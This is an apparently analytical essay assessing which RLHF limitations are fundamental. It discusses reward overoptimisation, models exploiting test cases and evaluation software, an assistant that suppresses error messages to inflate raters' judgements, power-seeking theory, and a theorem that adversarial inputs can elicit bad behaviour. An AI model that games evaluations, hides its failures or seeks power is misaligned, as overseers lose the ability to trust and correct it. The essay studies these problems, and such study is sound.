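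This is a worst-case result, and the limitation may matter less for a developer's actual goal. Zhao and colleagues argue that it does matter for reasoning. A strategy of checking one's work and backtracking may do fairly well on every problem without producing the most attractive answer to any of them, so comparisons penalise it.

However, RLHF can also use numerical scores instead of comparisons. Zhao and colleagues note that with such scores, even noisy ones, standard reinforcement learning reaches the best achievable model given unlimited time and samples. The limit therefore comes from using comparisons, and a developer can overcome it within RLHF by collecting scores, provided that the raters' scores track real value.

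### Why a low average error is not enough

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons that resemble the ones it trained on, so a good result means that its average error is low on answers of that kind. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 answers in the data are ordinary, worth between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores them perfectly. The other is a strange answer worth −5, which the reward model scores at 5. The average error is 10/1,000, or 0.01, which looks excellent. A policy trained on this reward without a KL penalty would give the strange answer every time, and its true value is 6 lower than that of the best ordinary answer.

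A low enough average error does guarantee a good policy if every possible answer has some minimum share of the data. The largest error is at most the average error divided by that share, and the policy falls short of the best one by at most twice the largest error. In the example the minimum share is 0.001, so an average error below 0.0001 would keep the shortfall below 0.2. But a language model can produce so many different texts that the rarest have a share of practically zero, which makes the guarantee worthless.

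Rare questions cause similar trouble even when deployment matches training exactly. If one question in a million concerns a particular drug interaction, a dataset of 100,000 questions has about a 90% chance of containing none. A chatbot that answers 100 million questions will get about 100 of them. More data would help in this case, but not with a drug that came onto the market after the developer had collected the data.

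One response is to use a pessimistic reward model, which gives an answer a low score when thin data leave its value uncertain. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on the plain fitted reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic reward succeeds. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports good policies from such a model even without the usual penalty for moving away from the base model.

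Zhu and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the data cover the relevant answers well enough. The 2025 guarantee uses a similar measure of coverage and also assumes that the reward model could represent the true reward, which is doubtful given the difficulties with scalar rewards. Still, with pessimism, the reward model does not have to be right about every strange answer, as long as it does not overrate answers that the data cover poorly.

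### Correct rewards and the wrong lesson

A policy can learn the wrong lesson even when every reward is correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) retells the standard example, which comes from a video game. An agent received a reward only for collecting a coin, which was at the end of the level during training. The agent learned to go to the end of the level, and it kept doing so when the coin was elsewhere.

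Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, produced the same failure in language models. They turned maths problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on 1,266 of them by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct choice. The correct answer was always option A in one version of the training set, while the other version had the same questions with the options shuffled, and every reward was correct in both.

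Training in which the answer was always A reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 82% to 31% on 135 new questions with shuffled options, where guessing would score 25%. The model chose A 94% of the time. Some models calculated the right number but still chose A. For a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, an automatic check of the final number found this in 19% of answers, while a language model acting as judge found it in 66%, so the exact rate is unclear.

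Some larger Qwen models stayed accurate under the same rewards, so correct but ambiguous rewards can teach a model the wrong lesson without always doing so. When the researchers continued training on shuffled questions, some models recovered, but others kept part of the habit. Two runs of a smaller Qwen model still chose A on about 84% of 50 questions from other subjects, though that test is too small to give more than an indication.

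This is also non-identifiability, but here several policies fit the same rewards, rather than several rewards fitting the same feedback. More questions with the answer at A would only have strengthened the habit of choosing A. Shuffling the options prevented it without adding any questions. Mishra and colleagues could do this because they knew which feature was misleading, but a developer usually doesn't know which of the thousands of possible features in ordinary text are misleading.

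There may also be a remedy that does not require all of that knowledge. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the usual training objective, which maximises average reward, with one that minimises worst-case regret. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best possible policy in a given situation. If the coin lies elsewhere in one level out of 1,000, a policy that ignores the coin loses only 0.1% of the average reward, but its regret in that level is the full reward available there.

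The paper proves that this kind of misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately achieves the first objective but not when it approximately achieves the second. In small grid worlds, methods that aim at low regret were more robust, though they did not always find the intended policy. If the approach worked for chatbots, a developer could use it within RLHF. But it only protects against misgeneralisation in situations that training can generate, so somebody still has to ensure that training can produce levels with the coin in a different place.

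### Many cheap labels or a few rich ones

Limited budgets create the survey's two trade-offs, one between the cost and quality of feedback and the other between its richness and efficiency. A developer with unlimited money could buy careful scores and written critiques for every example. For a fixed budget, the flat curve that Aouad and colleagues found gives some guidance.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 hours of raters' time, and a comparison takes one minute while a careful score takes five. The developer can collect 60,000 comparisons, or split the time evenly and collect 30,000 comparisons and 6,000 scores. The first option gives a $\sqrt{\ln M}$ of 3.32 and the second 3.21, so halving the comparisons reduces this term by about 3%. In return, the developer gets information about how much better one answer is than another, which no number of error-free comparisons can provide. This calculation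 ignores the inconsistency of human scores, but it suggests that developers can often collect scores while losing little from having fewer comparisons.

Other kinds of feedback have drawbacks besides the time they take. Casper and colleagues report that corrections depend on the rater's skill, that category labels mislead when no available category fits, and that written comments are hard to turn into a reward. They also suggest choosing examples more selectively, for instance by asking raters about answers on which the reward model is uncertain. This depends on the model's uncertainty estimates, which they warn can be unreliable. In the medical example, a reward model that had learned to favor citations would be confident about the pair it got wrong.

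### Does finite data mark out RLHF?

The argument from finite samples applies equally to a spam filter, so one objection is that it cannot mark out RLHF at all.

The objection looks strong when comparisons are set beside alternatives such as demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues find that demonstrations generally leave more about the reward undetermined. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or Y with equal chance. A reward that gives 1 for each outcome has the same average as one that gives 3 for X and −1 for Y, so an expert would behave the same way under both. If the action always leads to Y in deployment, the first reward gives 1 and the second −1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when the consequences of actions change in this way, a reward learned from demonstrations can be essentially anything for the affected actions. Exact comparisons under the standard formula do not have this particular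 ambiguity.

Replacing human feedback with an automatic check removes the shortage of labels, since a program can score any number of attempts, but models can still misgeneralise. Mishra and colleagues used an automatic check that was always right, but their models learned to pick A anyway.

The combination of two difficulties may be more particular to RLHF. A policy in training chooses the answers that the reward model scores, so it can move towards answers the raters never saw, whereas an image classifier does not choose the pictures it receives. Each new label also takes a person's time. But other methods that train against a learned reward share the first difficulty, and methods that rely on demonstrations share the second. Finite data alone therefore does not make the limitation fundamental by the survey's definition, because changing the method would not remove the problem.

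### Not perfect and not good enough

The survey's argument rules out only a perfect sample, and developers rarely need one. Skalse and colleagues use a more practical standard called ambiguity tolerance. Uncertainty about the reward does not matter if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise concludes that RLHF can produce useful policies even though the data only partly determine the reward.

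*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) argues that, except for simple feedback and applications, it is hard to check whether a particular use meets this standard, because that requires checking whether all the rewards that fit the data are equivalent. The paper proposes a robust method that does not require this check.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a reward can stop being good enough as AI systems improve. They consider an agent that pursues a fixed objective defined only by outcomes. A robot with random controls falls over and does little harm, while a superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary objective might rearrange the world to satisfy it. An objective learned from people is less arbitrary, but under their conditions a sufficiently capable agent pursuing it still causes catastrophe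 unless the designer provides a prohibitively large amount of information about what people want. One comparison provides at most one bit, so 300,000 comparisons provide at most 300,000 bits. They also find that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount gives valuable results with the same imperfect objective.

Their argument is weaker for present RLHF than for the systems they have in mind. A reward model starts from a pretrained language model, so it gets information about human preferences from pretraining as well as from the comparisons. Developers also collect new feedback and update the reward, whereas the argument concerns a fixed objective. But updating helps only if the harm is small enough to correct afterwards, which becomes less likely as the agent becomes more capable.

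The two standards give the survey's labels different meanings:

| Survey's fundamental problem | If the standard is perfection | If the standard is good enough for a stated use |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model misgeneralises from correct labels | Fundamental, as for any learned model | Tractable if raters can compare the cases on which the candidate rewards differ |
| Policy fails in deployment despite correct rewards | Fundamental, as for any learned model | Tractable if training varies the misleading features and the use tolerates rare failures |
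| Cost against quality of feedback | Fundamental under any finite budget | Tractable if the budget buys enough quality |
| Richness against efficiency of feedback | Fundamental under any finite budget | Tractable if a mixture of feedback types is enough |

Under the second standard, whether a limitation is fundamental or tractable depends on the use and the level of capability. An error rate of one in 1,000 may be acceptable in a chatbot that recommends films, but a hospital that relied on a model with that error rate for a million drug doses would get about 1,000 of them wrong. The same RLHF method, with the same data, could have a tractable problem in the first setting and a fundamental one in the second.

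## Does optimising the reward add a limit of its own?

Reinforcement learning selects for the reward model's errors, as the example of the overrated strange answer showed. A reward model that errs on one in 1,000 of the base model's answers will therefore err more often on the trained policy's answers.

Picking the best of many answers illustrates how large this effect can be. Suppose the true values of answers and the reward model's errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. If a developer samples 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, its score is on average about 4.6 above the mean, but its true value is only about 2.3 above, so half of the apparent gain is error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the general rule for errors like these: the real share of the gain is the variance of the true value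 divided by the sum of the two variances.

Under this rule, a higher score still means a higher true value on average, so optimisation never does harm, although the true value rises less than the score does. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true value fell after enough optimisation while the score continued to rise.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Finding the point where answers start to get worse would normally take many new human judgements. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human judges with a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its score as an answer's true value. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better, and held back a tenth for testing. They used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy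 and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

They optimised with best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and with reinforcement learning. Only reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters. For both, they used $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, to measure how far the outputs had moved. With best-of-n the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so keeping the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of 5.9 and a $d$ of 2.4.

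Two curves fitted the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

Here $R$ is the improvement over the starting policy. The coefficient $a$ governs the early gains, $b$ governs how quickly further optimisation erodes them, and both differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the first curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then accurately predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. They think the second curve is probably wrong very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

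With $a = 1$, the first curve gives these gains:

| Distance $d$ | Gain if $b = 0.25$ | Gain if $b = 0.125$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 1.00 (peak) | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.00 (peak) |
| 6 | −3.00 | 1.50 |
| 8 | −8.00 | 0 |

The peak lies at $d = a/2b$ and its height is $a^2/4b$, so halving $b$ doubles both. However, reaching the new peak by best-of-n sampling would mean choosing from about 24 million answers, compared with about 150 for the original.

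For reinforcement learning, the peak lies at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, and its height is $b$ times that distance. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.4, at a distance of 2.7. Halving $b$ to 0.25 moves the peak to a distance of 20 and raises the gain to 5.0. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest why the quality of the reward model matters. In the reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues could keep $a$ fixed across reward models of different sizes, while $b$ shrank smoothly as the reward models grew.

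Gao and colleagues also found that a policy with six billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same distance, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model sooner, but a comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence about much larger policies. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance. It only made the policy stop earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

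They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, such as extremely long answers when the reward model has learned to favour length.

### Is a moving peak a fundamental limit?

The curves are consistent with the survey's reason for calling reward hacking fundamental, which is that nobody can rule it out while the reward model has errors. But they also show that a developer who stops optimising at the peak gets a better policy than the initial one while still using RLHF. A given reward model limits how much the policy can improve.

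More data raises this limit slowly. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data, but Aouad and colleagues, whose flat curve for the best achievable gain came up earlier, also derive how much optimisation a dataset justifies. If $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$, $p$ and $M$ are as before. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, allowing more divergence cannot raise this ceiling, and it risks overoptimisation. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. The trend in the data held when random noise reversed a third of the labels, and when the researchers replaced best-of-n with an idealised form of KL-penalised reinforcement learning. The ceiling applies to any method that learns from the same comparisons, so part of the limit comes from the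 data rather than from the optimiser.

The gold score still peaks and then falls when the policy is trained on preferences directly, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies such methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score, and finds that the reinforcement learning curve fits them too. Correcting for answer length did not reduce the problem and may have made it worse. A developer who switches from narrow RLHF to these methods to escape reward hacking will probably see the same rise and fall.

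Collecting new feedback during training helps more. Gao and colleagues calculate that if a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and trains a fresh reward model for each, the gain rises by $b\,d\ln k$. With $b = 0.25$ and $d = 20$, four rounds would add 6.9 to the original 5.0. The calculation assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and these assumptions cannot hold for an unlimited number of rounds. Repeated rounds are already part of ordinary RLHF, so this is a remedy within the method.

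The harder problem is knowing where the peak is, because the proxy score doesn't show when the policy has passed it. Gao and colleagues could check their gold model at every step, but a developer has to ask people to judge the optimised answers, which works only if people can judge them. The gold model also leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what they want, which Gao and colleagues name as their main limitation. Their results are therefore encouraging about errors in predicting raters, but don't cover errors in the ratings.

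### How rare are proxies that are safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward function a hackable pair if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no two policies differ in this way, a policy change that raises the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would rather have those two cleaned. But a proxy can omit something harmlessly. If it rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and omits the kitchen, it never reverses the owner's preference between two sets of rooms.

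The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic and kitchen is worth 2 to the owner and 1 under the proxy. A robot that cleans the attic and bedroom 60% of the time, and otherwise does nothing, earns 1.2 under both, so it ranks higher under the proxy despite being less useful to the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a robot may choose any randomised policy, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. Considering only near-optimal policies does not remove this limit. If the robot must choose from a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

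Language models sample their answers, so the result for randomised policies is the relevant one, although the proof covers only finite environments with rewards that depend on the current state and action. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable" and so cannot be safely optimised. The claim about safety goes further than the theorem. They acknowledge that hackability does not guarantee hacking, because training may never reach the policies that the proxy misranks. Their definition of hackability also includes cases where the proxy undervalues a very good outcome, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change.

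*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a looser definition. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on a base policy's behaviour, and the two may differ by any amount on behaviour that policy rarely or never produces. Hacking means that optimisation pushes the true reward below an acceptable level. This definition fits RLHF more closely, because a reward model usually works well on ordinary answers and starts to fail on unusual ones.

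Under stronger assumptions, optimising an incomplete objective can leave a person worse off than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider an optimiser whose objective omits some of the things a person cares about. In their example, a website's designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally. Attention is limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to no more than 100. The optimiser's objective includes only revenue and engagement. If the amounts start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, their total is 16. As the optimiser moves attention to revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four amounts are 5. Moving more attention still improves the objective, so the optimiser continues until diversity and well-being reach zero and the total is about 14.1.

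Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under three conditions, the eventual loss can be arbitrarily large whichever attributes the proxy includes. The optimiser must pursue one fixed proxy without limit. Changing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable, as happens when each attribute brings diminishing returns. At least one attribute the proxy omits must be able to fall very low.

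RLHF doesn't have to meet the first condition, because a KL penalty limits the optimisation and developers can replace the reward model. The same paper proves that if the person regularly updates the proxy to include whatever currently matters most, the system can make steady improvements, provided that it doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with people's reactions, and doesn't prevent the updates. These requirements are easy to meet for a chatbot in training but harder for an AI agent that can act on its own for days.

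Imperfect rewards are not unique to RLHF. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares rewards to business contracts, which are incomplete because covering every eventuality is impossible or too expensive. It recommends that researchers design systems on the assumption that rewards will remain imperfect.

### When a KL penalty fails

Whether a KL penalty limits the damage depends on how rare the reward model's very large errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if these errors are vanishingly rare (light-tailed), loosening the penalty allows the best policies to become arbitrarily useful. But if they are much less rare (heavy-tailed), some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model.

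This can happen with a single junk answer. Suppose the base model gives it with probability $10^{-12}$ and the reward model overrates it by 10,000. Raising its probability to one in 1,000 adds 10 to the policy's average reward, but the KL divergence is only about 0.02 because the relative probabilities of all other answers stay the same and their total probability falls by only 0.1%. At a penalty strength of 0.1, the penalty is 0.002. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an answer that rare would have an error of about 7, and the same change would add only 0.007. Gaining 10 from such errors would take a KL divergence of about 50.

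Kwa and colleagues searched for the extreme scores of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. They warn that future rewards may have heavy-tailed errors, because heavy tails are common in the real world. If they do, a developer could limit how much more likely any one answer becomes. Skalse and colleagues list one such method, the quantilizer, among the alternatives to maximising reward. It picks at random from, say, the top-scoring 1% of the base model's answers, so no answer can become more than 100 times as likely as it was in the base model, and the junk answer would remain practically impossible.

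The light-tailed result is reassuring, but Gao and colleagues still saw gold scores fall. A plausible explanation is that the reward model became systematically wrong as the policy moved away from familiar answers, which can lower true value without any single enormous error.

### A possibility to measure

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) are more cautious about these results in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety. They accept that stronger optimisation can expose a proxy's flaws, but note that it can also improve the real target, so the direction of the effect "must be estimated rather than assumed". A claim of overoptimisation would lose support if stronger optimisation improved both the proxy and an independent measure of the target, across training runs and conditions that the researchers had specified in advance.

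This is consistent with the theory, since optimising a hackable proxy can increase the true reward for a long time. It also fits the evidence. Skalse and colleagues report that Pan and colleagues built flawed rewards by hand for nine tasks, and that optimising them led to hacking in five.

Ulurmak and Kurban ask for independent measurement because a target measure that shares a judge or a reward model with the proxy can make the same mistakes and hide divergence. The experiments are also weak on this point. Gao and colleagues used versions of GPT-3 for all their gold and proxy models, and they themselves worried about correlation between reward models. On tasks that people cannot judge, the advice to estimate the direction is sound but hard to follow, and a developer would have to limit optimisation without knowing how much is too much.

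### Cheating without a human rater

Models can also exploit scorers that involve no human approval. METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR reported that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is longer if attempts in which the model cheated count as successes rather than failures, so the flaw in the scorer changes the measured capability. Ulurmak and Kurban describe a METR report of leading models exploiting visible test cases or the evaluation software instead of doing the task.

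The time-horizon estimate does not show why GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. Possible causes include reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, human feedback, examples in the pretraining text and the wording of the test. Comparing related models gives a better clue. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero, a variant trained further by reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero through automatic checks of its answers, so human approval probably did not cause the difference. Ulurmak and Kurban call the evidence suggestive, and it covers only one family of models on one benchmark.

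The cause is clearer in older cases because the programmers wrote the reward themselves. Skalse and colleagues mention a boat in a racing game that drove in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. So replacing human raters with a program can remove the problem of misleading a rater, but the program can have loopholes too.

### Do optimal agents seek power?

Casper and colleagues also classify power-seeking as fundamental, arguing that power is useful to agents. The main theoretical support is a 2021 result by Turner and colleagues. Skalse and colleagues summarise it as showing that optimal policies tend to seek power in most environments and for most reward functions. Power here means roughly the ability to reach many different outcomes.

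The reasoning is like a choice between two doors, where one leads to a single outcome, the other leads to three, and each outcome's reward is drawn at random from the same distribution. The best of the four outcomes is behind the second door 75% of the time, so for most rewards an optimal agent chooses the door with more options. Being switched off is like the first door because it leaves an agent very few options.

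This is a claim about most possible rewards, and developers do not choose rewards at random. If raters consistently mark down attempts to gain control, the reward model may give low scores to the outcomes behind the second door. As the example of +1 for each prescribed action showed, a reward can make any fixed way of behaving optimal, including one that avoids power. Whether RLHF finds such a reward depends on what raters notice, and the answer they read may not show that an agent tried to gain access to a computer system.

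The theorem also concerns optimal policies, and training rarely produces one. A trained model may have learned habits that earned reward during training without pursuing reward in new situations, like the video game agent that ignored the coin. The theorem doesn't determine whether such a model would seek power. The setting also matters, because an agent that works for days with access to money and software has many more options to preserve than a chatbot that answers one question. Skalse and colleagues attribute to Nick Bostrom, among others, the further argument that power-seeking makes even slightly wrong rewards potentially catastrophic, and note that nobody had rigorously established it.

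The theorem would apply equally if a developer replaced raters with automatic checks, because the developer would still be optimising a reward. The theorem would not cover a model trained only to imitate people, but that model could still copy any pursuit of influence in its examples.

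## Are many problems called tractable really fundamental?

Casper and colleagues called 13 of their 23 problems tractable, usually because they could name a remedy. Later work, and in one case the survey's own text, gives reasons to doubt five of those labels. To overturn a label, a critic has to show that the remedy fails and, under the survey's definition, that a method other than RLHF would do better. The case against the tractable label is strongest for vulnerability to adversaries. It succeeds in part for raters who see only some of the situation and for the evaluation of reward models, and it mostly fails for rater selection and mode collapse.

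### Raters who see only part of the situation

The robot hand that learned to block its raters' view of an object seems easy to correct, since a second camera would have shown them what it was doing. The survey's remedy is similar, which is to show raters everything the policy can observe.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when developers don't do this. They model a rater who sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer the option with the higher expected value under that belief. Even with unlimited comparisons from such a rater, ordinary RLHF learns how good each outcome looks instead of how good it is.

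In the paper's main example, an assistant tries to install software and the user reads a log of the results. The assistant can suppress error messages. The installation works half the time. A success is worth 10 to the user, a failure with a visible error −4, and a failure with a hidden error −8, because it takes longer to diagnose. Not trying is worth 0. If the log is silent, the user thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried. The user therefore values a silent log at −0.8, much better than the −4 for a visible error.

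| Assistant's policy | True average value | Average value as the user sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Try, and leave errors visible | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Try, and suppress errors | 1.0 | 4.6 |

RLHF would train the assistant to suppress errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy gains approval while making raters overestimate its results more than they would with a reference policy, here the best possible one. They call the opposite failure overjustification, in which a policy corrects raters' underestimates at the expense of its results. For example, a doctoral student might spend a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked and leave no time to discuss what to do next.

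They prove that if each outcome always produces the same observation, RLHF can go wrong only in these two ways. More precisely, if the policy that looks best is not truly optimal, and the policy that is truly best does not look optimal, then the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This is because apparent value equals true value plus the raters' overestimates minus their underestimates. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy, so its overestimates must be larger or its underestimates smaller.

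One reply is that the developer could correct for what raters cannot see. In the example, a user who thought silence hid a failure more than half the time would prefer the honest log, so a developer who discovered the trick could warn the raters. Lang and colleagues considered a stronger correction, in which the developer knows exactly what raters believe after each observation and uses that knowledge in training.

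Even then, unlimited feedback may leave the true reward undetermined. The log of a successful installation is the same whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors. If the user considers the two cases equally likely, the feedback determines only their average value. If that average is 10, the feedback is consistent with a value of 10 for both cases, but also with 0 for a success with errors visible and 20 for a success with errors suppressed. A developer who fit the second pair would again train the assistant to suppress errors. In general, feedback cannot distinguish two sets of values when their difference averages out, under the raters' beliefs, to the same constant for every observation.

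This ambiguity does not always arise. In a second example, about unwanted long logs, the feedback determines the values of all outcomes up to a constant that doesn't affect behaviour. Lang and colleagues tested the correction with simulated raters in four small cases where ordinary RLHF failed to learn the best policy. The corrected version found it in three, though they attribute one success to luck because their theory had predicted ambiguity. They also prove that without ambiguity, small mistakes about the raters' beliefs lead to only small mistakes about values. Real raters are harder to model because, as the researchers acknowledge, nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a complex environment.

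Showing raters more is a better remedy, because in theory the ambiguity left by unlimited comparisons under the standard formula is harmless when raters see everything. This remedy stays within RLHF. Training directly on preferences without a reward model would not help, because the same theorem applies to it.

But raters can realistically see everything only on small tasks. An agent that works for a day might leave thousands of lines of logs, and a rater with ten minutes will see only a fraction of them. Casper and colleagues concede that limits on time and attention can cause "effective partial observability" even when the full information is available. The developer then needs raters to judge work they don't have time to read in full, which is the problem of hard tasks that the survey calls fundamental. Partial observability is therefore tractable for the robot hand, but should be classed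 as fundamental for long, complex work. Letting raters question the policy about what it did might help, but only if its answers are truthful, and Lang and colleagues describe reliably getting truthful answers as an unsolved problem.

### Choosing the raters

The first problem the survey calls tractable is finding representative raters and getting good feedback from them. The existing pools were clearly unrepresentative. Casper and colleagues report that about half of the raters OpenAI worked with were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and about half were aged 25 to 34, while 68% of those Anthropic hired were white. OpenAI also selected raters partly for how well they agreed with its researchers. Casper and colleagues propose selecting and training raters better.

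Sahoo and colleagues dispute this remedy, because they regard failures of representation as computational necessities rather than engineering accidents. Selecting raters who agree reduces noise, but it also favours people who resemble one another. Recruiting a more varied group brings in more disagreement and more opportunities for someone to poison the data. Their trilemma states this as a conflict between three properties:

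- **Representativeness:** the reward model's estimate of a policy's value is within $\varepsilon$ of the average value that people in the population assign to it.
- **Tractability:** the data and computation required grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.
- **Robustness:** with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy's average value stays above a set minimum when conditions change or someone attacks the system.

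They claim that achieving a small $\varepsilon$ and a small $\delta$ together takes a number of operations that grows at least as fast as

$$\frac{\kappa\,2^{d}}{\varepsilon^2\,n\,\delta}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions along which context can vary, $n$ is apparently the size of the population, and $\kappa$ is a further scaling factor.

The paper states the trilemma informally and does not give a step-by-step proof, so its assumptions matter a great deal. The most important one concerns $d$, because each extra dimension doubles the compute required. With $d = 50$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.001$, a million people and $\kappa = 1$, the formula gives a minimum of about $10^{16}$ operations, which one modern AI chip can perform in seconds. With $d = 100$ it gives about $10^{31}$, far beyond any training run so far. Exponential growth is plausible if what a model learns in one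 context does not help it in any other. But language models are useful largely because they do generalise across contexts, and Sahoo and colleagues accept that their worst-case reasoning may overstate the compute needed in particular settings. The formula's minimum also falls as the population $n$ grows, although they argue that larger populations make the problem harder.

Their estimate that global representation would need 10 to 100 million samples is doubtful too. Their definition requires only an accurate average, and the number of people needed to estimate an average barely depends on the size of the population. If people score a policy between 0 and 1, about 18,400 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate the world average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. Estimating the averages for a million policies at once would take about 88,000 people. Real feedback consists of comparisons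 between answers, which carry less information, and random sampling of the world's population is hard. But these are problems of recruitment and interface design, the kind the survey calls tractable.

*WorldPM* suggests that more data would not be enough anyway. Its preference models did not get better at predicting small groups' preferences, even with a dataset in the range that Sahoo and colleagues ask for.

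A social argument is harder to dismiss than the computational one. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* points out that raters need the skills, equipment and opportunity to do data work, so even a globally recruited pool excludes most of the world. Paid raters also have an incentive to submit the judgements they expect their employers to want, and those employers are mostly American or at least Western. A rater in Nairobi may therefore submit a guess about what a company in California would like. Recruiting more such raters would not remove the bias, because they all face the same incentive.

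But the incentive comes from the terms of employment, which a developer can change. It could recruit raters by lottery, pay them the same whether or not they agree with its researchers, and have a public body write the rating criteria instead of leaving raters to interpret words such as "harmless", and the method would still be RLHF. The 2024 critique also calls value alignment an impossible task from a purely technical point of view, because values vary and societies keep renegotiating them. This may be right, but it concerns how to settle disagreements between people, a problem the survey already lists as fundamental under the heading of a diverse society. The narrower task of finding a better set of raters remains tractable. Sahoo and colleagues themselves write that current systems have vast room for improvement before they reach the theoretical limits.

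### Inputs designed to make a model fail

Of the five labels, "tractable" is hardest to defend for a policy's vulnerability to adversaries. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model's output distribution as a mixture:

$$P = \alpha P_{-} + (1-\alpha)P_{+}$$

"Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models" treats a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one, where $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad component before the model receives any input. Input shifts the weights towards whichever component better fits the text so far. The paper proves that if $\alpha$ is above zero and the two components differ enough, some input will make the whole model behave about as badly as the bad component. The length of input that guarantees this grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$.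 Reducing $\alpha$ a thousandfold, from one in 1,000 to one in a million, therefore only doubles the logarithm.

So the result covers any training that makes a behaviour rare without removing it, including RLHF with a KL penalty. The optimal policy multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by a factor that can be tiny but never zero, so any answer the base model could give remains possible. A lower reward for the behaviour reduces $\alpha$ but doesn't change the conclusion.

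The theorem shows that a harmful input exists, but not that an attacker would find it easily, and a strict cap on input length could in theory protect a model. The theorem also assumes the mixture. Wolf and colleagues could not extract the components of a real model, so they trained a separate copy of Llama 2 to behave badly and used it as a stand-in for $P_{-}$. The original model's behaviour then roughly followed their predictions.

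They also conjecture that RLHF could make matters worse in one respect. For the two behaviours they tested, they estimate that the difference between good and bad behaviour was about five times as large in an RLHF-trained model as in a pretrained one. A larger difference shortens the input that the theorem requires.

The success of robust optimisation, the survey's proposed remedy, depends on how well the model generalises to harmful inputs that developers did not find. In a small test reported in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) found that one open-weight model withstood some kinds of attack much better separately than in combination.

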